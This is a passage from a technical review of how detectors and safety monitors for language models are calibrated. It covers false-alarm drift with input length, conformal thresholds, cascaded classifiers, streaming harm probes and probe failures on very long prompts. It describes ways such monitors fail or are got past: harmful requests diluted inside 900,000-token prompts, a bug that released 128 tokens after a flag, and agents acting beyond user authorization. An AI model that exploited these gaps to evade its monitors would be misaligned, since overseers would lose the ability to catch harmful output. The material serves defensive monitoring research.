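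Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes using short prompts. One probe, which takes maxima over tokens, flagged 1.1% of short, harmless coding requests. When the researchers added whole code repositories to such requests, making the prompts more than 900,000 tokens long on average, the same probe flagged 82% of them.

The same thing happens when a designer sets the threshold for single pieces without accounting for how many pieces an input has. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, simulated workplaces in which one AI agent presses another to reveal a secret. A probe scored each call to the pressured agent's model. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls raised at least one alarm in 59% of harmless episodes. The rate would have been 69% if the calls were independent, so correlation between calls lowered the rate only a little. *Online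 Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids this mistake by defining the false alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step.

### When the harmless average moves too

The formula for the mean assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length. If the average at $n$ tokens is lower by $\delta$ than the average at $n_0$ tokens, the formula gets a second term:

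$$\alpha(n) = 1-\Phi\Big(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}+\frac{\delta\sqrt{\rho n}}{\sigma_0}\Big) .$$

If short human texts score lower on average than long ones, this term is positive and can more than cancel the first effect.

Janga and Zhan tested this on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. One of their detectors, Binoculars, compares how surprising a text is to two related language models. Another uses the text's log-likelihood, the average log probability that a language model gives each token. For each detector, they set one threshold on 200-token texts to target a 5% false positive rate, then applied it to shorter texts.

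| Tokens in the text | False positive rate, Binoculars | False positive rate, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The average Binoculars score of human text was the same at every length, so the simple formula applies. It predicts 36% at 10 tokens, somewhat above the measured rate.

The log-likelihood of human text averaged −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10, probably because a language model predicts words better once it has read some of the text. The scores of 10-token texts vary more than three times as much as those of 200-token texts, which by itself would cause many false alarms. But their average is so far below the threshold that few of them reach it, so the detector instead misses most machine-written text at this length.

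The false positive rate of watermark detectors also changes with text length. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues trained watermarks into the weights of open language models. Their detector averages a score over the tokens, with a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts with 200 tokens. For one model's watermark, this threshold flagged 1.4% of human texts with 100 tokens, 8.2% of those with 50 and 22.4% of those with 25. The first ten words of a text serve only as context, so a 25-token text has about 13 scored tokens, compared with 188 in a 200-token text. With those counts, the formula predicts a false positive rate of 27% for 25-token texts.

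In a second test, on texts of 100 to 500 tokens, the rate fell only from 1.42% to 0.38%, while the formula predicts a fall from about 5% to 0.01%. The formula assumes that all differences between human texts average out as the texts get longer, but some differences, such as those in topic or style, probably affect a whole text and remain. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the drift better than its size.

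### How much text is enough?

Correcting the threshold for short texts restores the false positive rate but doesn't add any evidence. If machine-written text has an average score of $\mu_1$ and a per-token standard deviation of $\sigma_1$, Janga and Zhan show that catching a share $1-\beta$ of it requires at least

$$n^* = \frac{(z_{1-\beta}\,\sigma_1+z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0)^2}{\rho\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}$$

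tokens. In their simulation, machine text scores a quarter of a standard deviation higher per token and $\rho$ is 0.54. To catch 80% of it with a 1% false positive rate, the formula requires 298 tokens. If the difference between human and machine text were half as large, the detector would need four times as many.

For the real log-likelihood detector, with a 5% false positive rate, the estimate is about 1,100 tokens. This is rough because the formula assumes that the averages don't depend on length, and for this detector they do. The longest texts tested were 200 tokens, and at that length the detector caught 36% of the machine-written ones.

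### A separate threshold for each range of lengths

The most direct remedy is to group harmless inputs by length and set a threshold for each group. Zhu, Ren and colleagues introduced this for detectors of machine-written text in *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025). They noticed that longer texts tended to get higher scores. A single threshold strict enough for the whole collection was therefore too strict for short texts, and many short machine-written texts went undetected.

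The method uses *conformal prediction*, a family of techniques that compare a new case with past cases by rank. Janga and Zhan describe it in terms of a p-value. For a text $x$ with score $s(x)$, let $C$ be a set of $m$ human texts from the same range of lengths. Then

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\text{number of texts in } C \text{ that score at least } s(x)}{m+1} ,$$

and the detector flags the text if $p(x)\le\alpha$. With 999 human texts and a target of 1%, it flags a new text only if at most nine of them score as high.

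This gives a guarantee if the new human text is *exchangeable* with the stored ones, meaning that it might just as well have been any of them. Its rank among the 1,000 texts is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. That matters for Binoculars, where thresholds based on a fitted normal curve gave false positive rates of 1.1% to 3.2% instead of the intended 5%.

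This approach works equally well with any pooling rule, including a mean, a maximum or an attention-weighted score. It accounts for correlation between pieces without estimating the effective number of independent pieces. It requires only the pooled scores of enough harmless inputs at each length.

A target of 1% requires at least 99 harmless inputs in each group, and a target of 0.1% requires 999. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets that might have been drawn, so with sets this small the actual rate depends heavily on which inputs are included. In simulations with a 1% target, a set of 100 texts produced actual rates between 0.02% and 3.7% in the middle 95% of trials. With 1,000 texts, the range was 0.5% to 1.8%.

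Wide length groups bring back the original problem. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens, the Binoculars rate was 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. With a separate threshold at each of six lengths, the average rate over 300 random splits of the data was between 4.9% and 5.1% for every detector and length. Groups of equal width work poorly because drift depends on the ratio between lengths. A group from 10 to 100 tokens covers a tenfold difference, while one from 1,000 to 1,090 covers a difference of only 9%. Limiting each group to a twofold difference in length would use the data better, though even that difference can raise the rate from 1% to 5% when the local scores are combined by taking their mean.

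The guarantee also covers only the mixture of harmless texts as a whole, not each kind of text in it. With the threshold for 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector had a false positive rate close to 5% overall, but 13.2% on Wikipedia articles and 0.8% on news. Janga and Zhan point out that non-native writers, whom several detectors flag too often, would need their own calibration set and test. Watermarks have less of this problem. Using the same threshold throughout, Xue and colleagues found false positive rates between 0.8% and 1.3% on human text and on unwatermarked output from two models.

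### Declining to answer

At 10 tokens, a correctly calibrated log-likelihood detector flagged 4.8% of human texts and 3.7% of machine-written ones. A flag at this length is useless as evidence of machine writing, even though the false positive rate is on target.

Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for abstaining. For each length, they measure the share of known machine-written texts that the calibrated threshold catches, with a confidence interval. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen minimum, the detector reports that there isn't enough evidence at that length. The decision to abstain depends only on the text's length, not its score, so the false positive guarantee still holds for the texts that get a verdict.

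With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors in the study abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens, where it caught 59% of machine-written texts.

As the earlier calculation showed, long inputs are difficult for a detector that uses the maximum score. Abstaining is also harder for a safety filter than for a plagiarism checker, because the filter still has to block the request or let it through. It can instead pass uncertain inputs to a better detector.

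### Cascades

A *cascade* runs a detector that uses little compute on every input, then sends only the inputs it flags to a detector that uses more. If the first stage flags a share $a_1$ of harmless inputs and the second flags a share $a_2$ of those, the final false positive rate is $a_1a_2$. Sensitivity multiplies in the same way. If the first stage catches a share $s_1$ of real cases and the second confirms a share $s_2$ of those, the cascade catches a share $s_1s_2$.

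The first stage should therefore have a loose threshold, because the second stage checks its false alarms but nothing checks its misses. A loose threshold also makes some drift with length tolerable, since the drift then adds computation instead of causing wrong verdicts. When the local scores are combined by taking their maximum, however, the extra inputs sent on are mostly long ones, which take the most computation to read.

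*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic that screens for attempts to get weapons-related information from Claude. The first stage is a probe, and the second is a small language model trained for the task. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. Some of the flagged exchanges may be real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%. An earlier version that used a small language model as its first stage escalated about 10%.

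For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the language model's, weighted 0.45. Combining them helps because the two stages tend to make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the language model's than two language models' scores agreed with each other. If both stages wrongly flagged the same harmless texts, the second would correct very few of the first's errors.

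Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds at the first stage of their cascade, which clears prompts with a low probe score, flags those with a high one and defers the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts deferred, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and some versions beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide. Deferring prompts beyond the best point made the results worse, because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. The drawback of the upper threshold is that prompts above it get no second check. If probe scores rise with length, those prompts will include harmless long ones.

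Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of how sensitivities multiply across two stages. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode checks its riskier actions before they run. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about the actions the first one flagged. Adding the second stage lowered the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The second stage thus removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct flags.

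These rates are per action, so longer sessions are again more likely to include a false alarm. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one. Anthropic's system lets the agent look for a safer approach after an alarm, and turns to a person only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The verdict on the whole session therefore depends on a count of blocked actions instead of the maximum score.

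### When almost everything is harmless

Even a well-calibrated threshold may produce mostly false alarms if real cases are rare, as in the earlier ChatGPT example. Suppose a company checks a million transcripts a day, and ten of them are bad. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1% per transcript catches eight of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 0.8% of its alarms are correct, and catching all ten bad transcripts would raise that to just 1%.

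In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is bad, the share of alarms that are right, or *precision*, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false positive rate}} .$$

The detector in the example would need a false positive rate of eight in a million for half of its alarms to be correct. If it takes the maximum over 1,000 independent pieces, it can raise only one false alarm per 125 million harmless pieces. Adding a second stage is a more realistic way to improve precision. If that stage removed 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones, like the one in Claude Code, it would leave about 50 false alarms and seven correct ones a day.

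Published tests seldom resemble these conditions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the researchers' own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, 7.6% of its alarms were correct, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. At 0.1%, 0.4% would be correct. The share of correct alarms at the 2% rate also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. A change in the mix of lengths could have a similar effect.

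In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the pooled test runs were failures, and between 97% and 99% of alarms were right. If only one run in a hundred failed, the same detector at the same threshold would fall from 97% precision to about 5%. The paper recommends choosing the threshold by how many alarms a team can handle. A team that can read 100 alarms a day would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% on the million transcripts in the example, and the detector would then be judged by how many of the ten bad transcripts it still catches.

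Reading all 1,000 alarms at five minutes each would take 83 hours a day, and people who see mostly false alarms stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during a coding task. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, the product Anthropic was testing, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

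## Verdicts given while the text is still being written

Chatbots show their answers word by word as the model produces them. A filter that waits for the complete answer either delays showing it or lets the user read harmful text before there is a verdict. A streaming detector instead computes a score at every token and stops the answer as soon as one exceeds the threshold.

### One alarm ends the answer

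If $s_t$ is the score after token $t$, a streaming detector flags the answer when any $s_t$ exceeds the threshold, which is the same as

$$\max_t s_t > \text{threshold} .$$

The verdict on the whole answer is therefore a maximum over time, even if nobody chose that rule. Published tests use the same rule. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts a text as unsafe if the detector triggers at any time. Under this rule, a long harmless answer has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one.

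Choosing another pooling rule for $s_t$ doesn't remove the maximum. Suppose a designer averages all the token scores so far and sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers have a final average above it. If the scores are independent and standard normal, that threshold is 0.074. But after one token the average is just that token's score, so the threshold would stop 47% of harmless answers at the first token.

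Some detectors build the maximum into the score itself. *TRACE* (2026) computes a cumulative risk that cannot fall as the answer continues. It compares this risk with the score from an earlier detector, Kelp. Kelp's token probabilities can fall, but its streaming score is the highest probability so far.

Another option is to check less often. The streaming model in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies every token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, while *SentGuard* runs only at the end of each sentence. In a 1,000-token answer with 20-token sentences, that means 50 checks instead of 1,000, and each check covers only complete sentences. But the user may see all of a harmful sentence before the check runs.

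### A label for the whole, a score for every token

The maximum also complicates training. As usual in multiple-instance learning, most labels cover only the whole input, which here is a prompt and its answer. The simplest solution is to copy the label to every token, but this marks the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exchanges that share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Let $p$ be the probability of harm that the detector gives at some point in the opening. The usual training loss is $-\ln p$ for the exchange labeled harmful and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the other. Their sum is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so training pushes the detector toward 50% on the harmless opening. That is a correct forecast of how the exchange will end, but it is useless as a reason to stop the answer.

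Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, measured how much this matters for a detector that reads the internal states of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. On one benchmark, the detector raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful answers when the label was copied to every token throughout training. With refined labels, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31 harmful answers. When only the score at the last token counted, the F1 score was 92.7 out of 100 with copied labels and 93.7 with refined labels. When an alarm at any token counted, the scores were 87.7 and 93.6. Both versions used a threshold of 0.5, so a stricter threshold might have closed part of the gap.

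The refined labels come from the detector's own scores. In the first pass over the training data, every token of a harmful answer has the label 1. Wei and colleagues then gradually replace each token's label with the share of the answer's total rise in predicted risk that had happened by that token. If nearly all of the rise came at token 300, the new labels are close to 0 before that token and close to 1 after it. This works only if the first pass puts the rise in roughly the right place.

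People or models can also label the tokens directly. *From Judgment to Interference* did this for 29,000 prompts and answers, but such labels are expensive and must be redone for each new kind of harm. Anthropic has mostly used labels for whole exchanges, and three studies involving its researchers test different ways of training on them.

### Training on the running maximum

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained language models to screen Claude's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. The output classifier predicts at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its loss sums the prediction errors at all positions and adds a term that preserves the model's ability to predict text.

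The researchers considered two ways to define the prediction at token $t$. The direct version is $\sigma(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the logit at that token and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. The other is the highest probability so far, or *cumulative maximum*:

$$p_t = \max_{j\le t}\sigma(z_j) .$$

The cumulative maximum matches how the classifier works in use, because a stop can't be taken back. Suppose a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens has its highest score at token 100. The direct version penalizes that score once. With the cumulative maximum, that score is the prediction at every position from token 100 to the end, so it is penalized 901 times. Sharma and colleagues found that using the cumulative maximum improved performance.

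It can also make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token so far gets a training signal. In the example, 901 error terms all lower the score of token 100, and the 900 tokens after it get no signal. Once its score has dropped enough for another token to become the highest, the entire signal moves to that token. In harmful answers, the highest score early in training may belong to an irrelevant word, because the scores are still close to random. Training then raises that word's score, which makes it more likely to stay the highest.

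Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the direct version and move gradually to the maximum:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{j\le t}\sigma(z_j) .$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first every token gets a signal, and by the time the maximum takes over, the scores are no longer random.

This doesn't solve the problem of the harmless opening. Before the harm begins, the cumulative maximum is low but the label is still 1, so training keeps raising the highest score in the opening.

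### Averaging 16 tokens and weighting the loss

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues changed both the score and the loss for the first-stage probe in Anthropic's cascade. The probe computes a logit $z_t$ at each token from the activations of all the model's layers. During training, they replace it with $\bar z_t$, the average of the last 16 logits. If one of these logits is 20 and the other 15 are −2, the average is about −0.6, which still counts as harmless. Taking the maximum of these averages over time gives the maximum of rolling means described earlier, with a window of 16 tokens.

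The second change is to weight the loss at each position with a softmax over the averaged logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}} .$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss for label $y$, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. The weights are similar to those in the softmax-weighted mean, but they combine losses instead of combining scores into one prediction, so the probe still makes a separate prediction at every position.

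The probe can now score a harmless opening as harmless in both of the exchanges that share it, with almost no increase in loss. For example, the desired scores for a harmful exchange might be a logit of −5 at each of 200 opening positions and +5 at each of the 50 harmful positions that follow. Each opening position has a large loss of 5.0 because its label is wrong, but its weight is $e^{-10}$ times that of a harmful position, or about 1/22,000. Together, the 200 opening positions get 0.02% of the weight and add only 0.0009 to the loss.

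The table compares this loss with a plain average over positions.

| Exchange with 250 positions | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 200 positions at −5, then 50 at +5 | 4.0 | 0.008 |
| Harmful, all positions at −5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Harmless, 249 positions at −5, one at +5 | 0.027 | 4.95 |

The second row shows that the probe can't avoid the loss by calling everything harmless. The weights always sum to 1, so if no position stands out, all positions count equally. In the last row, one false alarm produces almost as much loss as completely missing a harmful exchange. This is appropriate for a streaming detector because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

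Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information from a model. None of these people had contributed to the training data. They set each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Each change alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together reduced it most. The full probe, which reads all layers, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

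The new loss also beat the cumulative maximum and the gradual version from 2025. That comparison used probes with a single linear layer, but the 2025 classifier was a complete language model, so the older loss may still suit the system it was designed for.

### Eight windows instead of one

A 16-token window can still fill up with alarming words in a harmless conversation. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a novelist asks for names for invented diseases. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged the request, apparently because one of the suggested names contained the word "Ebola".

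He et al. keep the 16-token windows but train on the average of the eight highest window scores. Each exchange has a single loss, which compares this average with the exchange's label. A harmless opening gets no training signal unless one of its windows is among the top eight.

They also add a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. Each window has a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$, which is larger for more suspicious windows, and the penalty is the weighted variance

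$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the $\bar z_t$ with the same weights. A harmless text with one sharp peak has a high variance, so training flattens the peak. Harmful exchanges are exempt because their evidence may really be uneven, such as a request near the start and details much later. Applying the penalty to them as well made the results slightly worse.

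The table shows results on biology-related tests for three open language models. The values are *log-space AUROC*, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and puts them on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the lowest rates.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Softmax-weighted loss with penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
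| Top eight windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Top eight windows with penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

He and colleagues also report that sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate improved by 35.55%. This most likely means percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35 and 82.15 for Llama 3.1. Ordinary AUROC rose by only 0.8 points, from 97.4 to 98.2, so it would have shown little of the improvement.

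Nearly all of the gain comes from the test set made up of biology conversations, where Gemma 2's score rose from about 47 to 74. On the other biology test set, whose harmless examples are ordinary WildChat conversations, it rose from 94.2 to 95.2. One would expect a larger gain on the biology conversations if the older probe reacts to technical words. But a probe that waits for the complete exchange and takes a softmax-weighted mean scored 73.1 on that set, so for this model the new method mainly brought streaming detection up to the level of a probe that waits.

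The gain is more convincing than the explanation for it. He and colleagues describe the top-eight rule as requiring several windows to agree. But a new 16-token window starts at every token, so one extreme token raises 16 windows at once, enough to fill all eight places. The penalty is supposed to favor evidence that forms a continuous passage, but the variance doesn't depend on the order of the windows. The table shows that the top-eight rule contributes far more than the penalty, but it doesn't show why.

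The advantage over the softmax-weighted loss was smaller for chemistry, at 1.7 to 2.8 points, and the method fell behind on six general datasets about high-stakes situations, such as medical and mental health conversations. He and colleagues write that it trailed the best probe by at most 1.4 points on these datasets, but averaging their published scores for all six puts it 2.4 to 4.4 points behind an attention probe that reads the whole text. They suggest that the method did worse because "high-stakes" is defined more loosely and the texts are shorter. Evidence has less room to build up in the general examples, which average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related ones.

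The top-eight probe also still makes mistakes because of vocabulary. It flagged people asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Long professional conversations full of technical terms remain difficult because their scores are high throughout, so requiring sustained evidence will not filter them out.

### The moving average at run time

A 16-token window requires the system to store the last 16 logits for every conversation. In use, both Cunningham and colleagues and He and colleagues apply an *exponential moving average*, which stores only one number:

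$$m_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)m_{t-1} .$$

Each new logit gets a weight of $\gamma$, and the weights of all earlier logits are multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value in He and colleagues, a logit's weight halves about every seven tokens.

Suppose the logits have been at −4 for a while and the threshold is 0. In one text, a single token scores +8 and the next ones return to −4. In another, every token from some point on scores +2.

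| Tokens since the change began | Spike, moving average | Rise, moving average | Spike, 16-token window | Rise, 16-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.80 | −3.40 | −3.25 | −3.63 |
| 5 | −3.21 | −1.54 | −3.25 | −2.13 |
| 10 | −3.54 | −0.09 | −3.25 | −0.25 |
| 11 | −3.58 | 0.12 | −3.25 | 0.13 |
| 16 | −3.75 | 0.89 | −3.25 | 2.00 |

The spike never comes close to the threshold, since a single token would need a logit of 36 to set off the alarm. The sustained rise sets off the alarm at the 11th token, although none of its tokens scores as high as the spike. Without smoothing, any threshold that catches the rise would also flag the spike.

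The drawback is a delay of ten tokens, and a harmful passage of ten tokens at this strength would go unnoticed. A larger $\gamma$ reacts faster but smooths less. He et al. tried values from 0.1 to 0.7, and results worsened steadily as $\gamma$ increased. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, uses 0.3, which halves a token's weight about every two tokens. Its AUROC was stable over a wide range of values. The best setting probably depends on how long the harmful passages are and how noisy the token scores are.

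Smoothing also leaves fewer separate chances for a false alarm, as blurring does in anomaly maps. If token scores are independent, a moving average with $\gamma = 0.1$ has less than a quarter of their standard deviation.

A detector can instead wait for several alarms in a row. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a "debounced" trigger, named after the circuits that keep one press of a button from registering twice. Requiring five consecutive scores above the threshold is the same as taking the lowest score in each run of five and checking whether the highest of these exceeds the threshold. This is stricter than averaging, because one low-scoring token, such as a comma, restarts the count.

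### An alarm that comes too late

A maximum over time records whether an alarm occurred but not when. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the user had already read something harmful. They note that this counting rule may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied the timing of alarms for a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. They set each detector's threshold so that at most 5% of normal validation answers would ever raise an alarm, then compared the time of the first alarm with the start of the loop.

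A rule that only checks whether an answer has reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC for detecting looping answers, because they all reach that limit. It fires at the last token, so it can never give a warning. Probes on the different layers of one model all had an AUROC above 0.96, but the share of the 256 tokens before the loop that a probe flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

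On two of the three models tested, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. On the third, Mistral 7B, it came after the loop had started. A detector that fires at random will sometimes fire before the loop by luck, so De Negri and colleagues used random alarms as a baseline. The probes did better than this baseline on all three models, though on Mistral they warned in time for fewer than half of the loops they detected.

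A single threshold can raise alarms earlier than more elaborate statistical tests. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared a single threshold with sequential tests that model the scores separately at each step. On step-by-step solutions to math problems, the tests caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through on average.

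The system also has to stop the answer when the classifier flags it. When people tried to break the 2025 classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a method that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the method's success to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

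## Probes trained on short text and used on very long prompts

In He and colleagues' tests of streaming probes, the weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, while Gemini accepts prompts more than 300 times as long. Researchers still tend to train probes on short texts because training requires every token's activations, which take up a lot of memory for long texts. A pooling rule that works well on short texts may miss most attacks in long texts, or flag most harmless long texts.

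### Six pooling rules on short conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares six pooling rules for detecting conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences. One pair of training texts consists of a high-stakes request for help assessing whether a dam will fail and a low-stakes request for park ideas.

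GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts of roughly 20 to 200 words each. The test texts came from six other collections, including chatbot conversations, medical records and messages about mental health. Half of the test texts were high-stakes, and none was longer than 4,000 tokens.

Every probe used activations from the same layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Five of the six rules appeared earlier: the mean, the maximum, the highest average over 40 neighboring tokens, a softmax-weighted mean and attention pooling. The sixth uses only the last token, which can work because a language model's activations at each token draw on all the text before it. Attention pooling uses one trained vector to weight each token and another to score it.

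Attention, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, with small differences between them. The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six collections. The softmax rule scored slightly higher on the test data, and the mean did best when there were few training examples. The softmax rule used a temperature of 5, so a token had to score 11.5 higher than another to get ten times its weight. This makes the rule close to a plain mean unless token scores vary widely.

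McKenzie and colleagues think these three rules did best because they use every token, and the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole text. For example, a question about a dose of medicine has higher stakes when it comes from someone whose child has just swallowed the pills than when it comes from a student. The maximum and the rolling average did almost as well on one collection of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to determine the label, but that collection had only 86 test examples.

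At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% would be acceptable.

Their hand-written test prompts also showed dilution. One prompt asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, and the harmless first part lowered its score. Attention can make this worse by putting the most weight on the wrong words. In a prompt about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had a high score, but "research" and "purposes" had the largest weights, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

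### A short request among 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested how well such probes work on much longer prompts. Their cyberattack probes used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The thresholds also came from short prompts.

The 812 long harmless prompts were the coding requests described earlier, with code repositories placed before or after them. They averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The published miss rates are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks. If so, each missed attack adds 0.4 percentage points to the miss rate.

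The table compares results on short and long prompts. The "heads" are separately trained scoring vectors within one probe, and the probe adds up their results.

| Pooling rule | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
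| Maximum for each of 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Maximum for each of 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum for each head in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The probes perform similarly on short prompts, so those results gave no sign that one probe would miss nearly every long attack and another would flag four out of five harmless prompts.

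Long prompts are also hard for language models that read the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for cyberattacks, missed 6.1% of the long attacks and flagged 0.7% of the long harmless prompts. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4% of the long attacks and 11.4% of the short ones.

### Why the mean and attention missed the attacks

Suppose an attack contains 500 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −5. The mean score is 0 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but −4.994 in a prompt of 900,000, only 0.006 above the mean without the attack. A separate threshold for long prompts would hardly help, because the mean scores of two harmless repositories probably differ by much more than that.

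Attention delays dilution but doesn't prevent it, because softmax spreads its weight over more tokens as the input grows. Suppose the 500 attack tokens have attention scores 5 higher than the rest. They get 99% of the weight in the prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 7.6% in the prompt of 900,000. The pooled score is then −4.2, still far from suspicious. To get half the weight in the long prompt, the attack tokens would need a gap of 7.5, which is larger than the probe needs on short training prompts.

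The formula for updating an attention probe while a prompt streams in shows the same effect. Kramár and colleagues point out that the system doesn't have to recompute all the weights at every token. For each head, it stores the pooled score so far, $A_n$, and the sum of the unnormalized weights, $Z_n$. If the next token has attention score $u_{n+1}$ and value $r_{n+1}$, then

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{u_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{u_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,\big(r_{n+1}-A_n\big) .$$

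Attention computed this way takes little compute even on a million tokens. But $Z$ keeps growing, so a typical token late in the prompt barely changes the score. An attack at the beginning does change it, but the code that follows gradually undoes that change.

In Kramár and colleagues' measurements, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. In a second set of results, with different error weights, it again flagged none of the harmless prompts and missed 92% of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that attention over-triggers on long prompts, but that would mean too many false alarms, not missed attacks. The measurements are the better guide because flattening would also cause missed attacks.

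### Why the maxima raised false alarms

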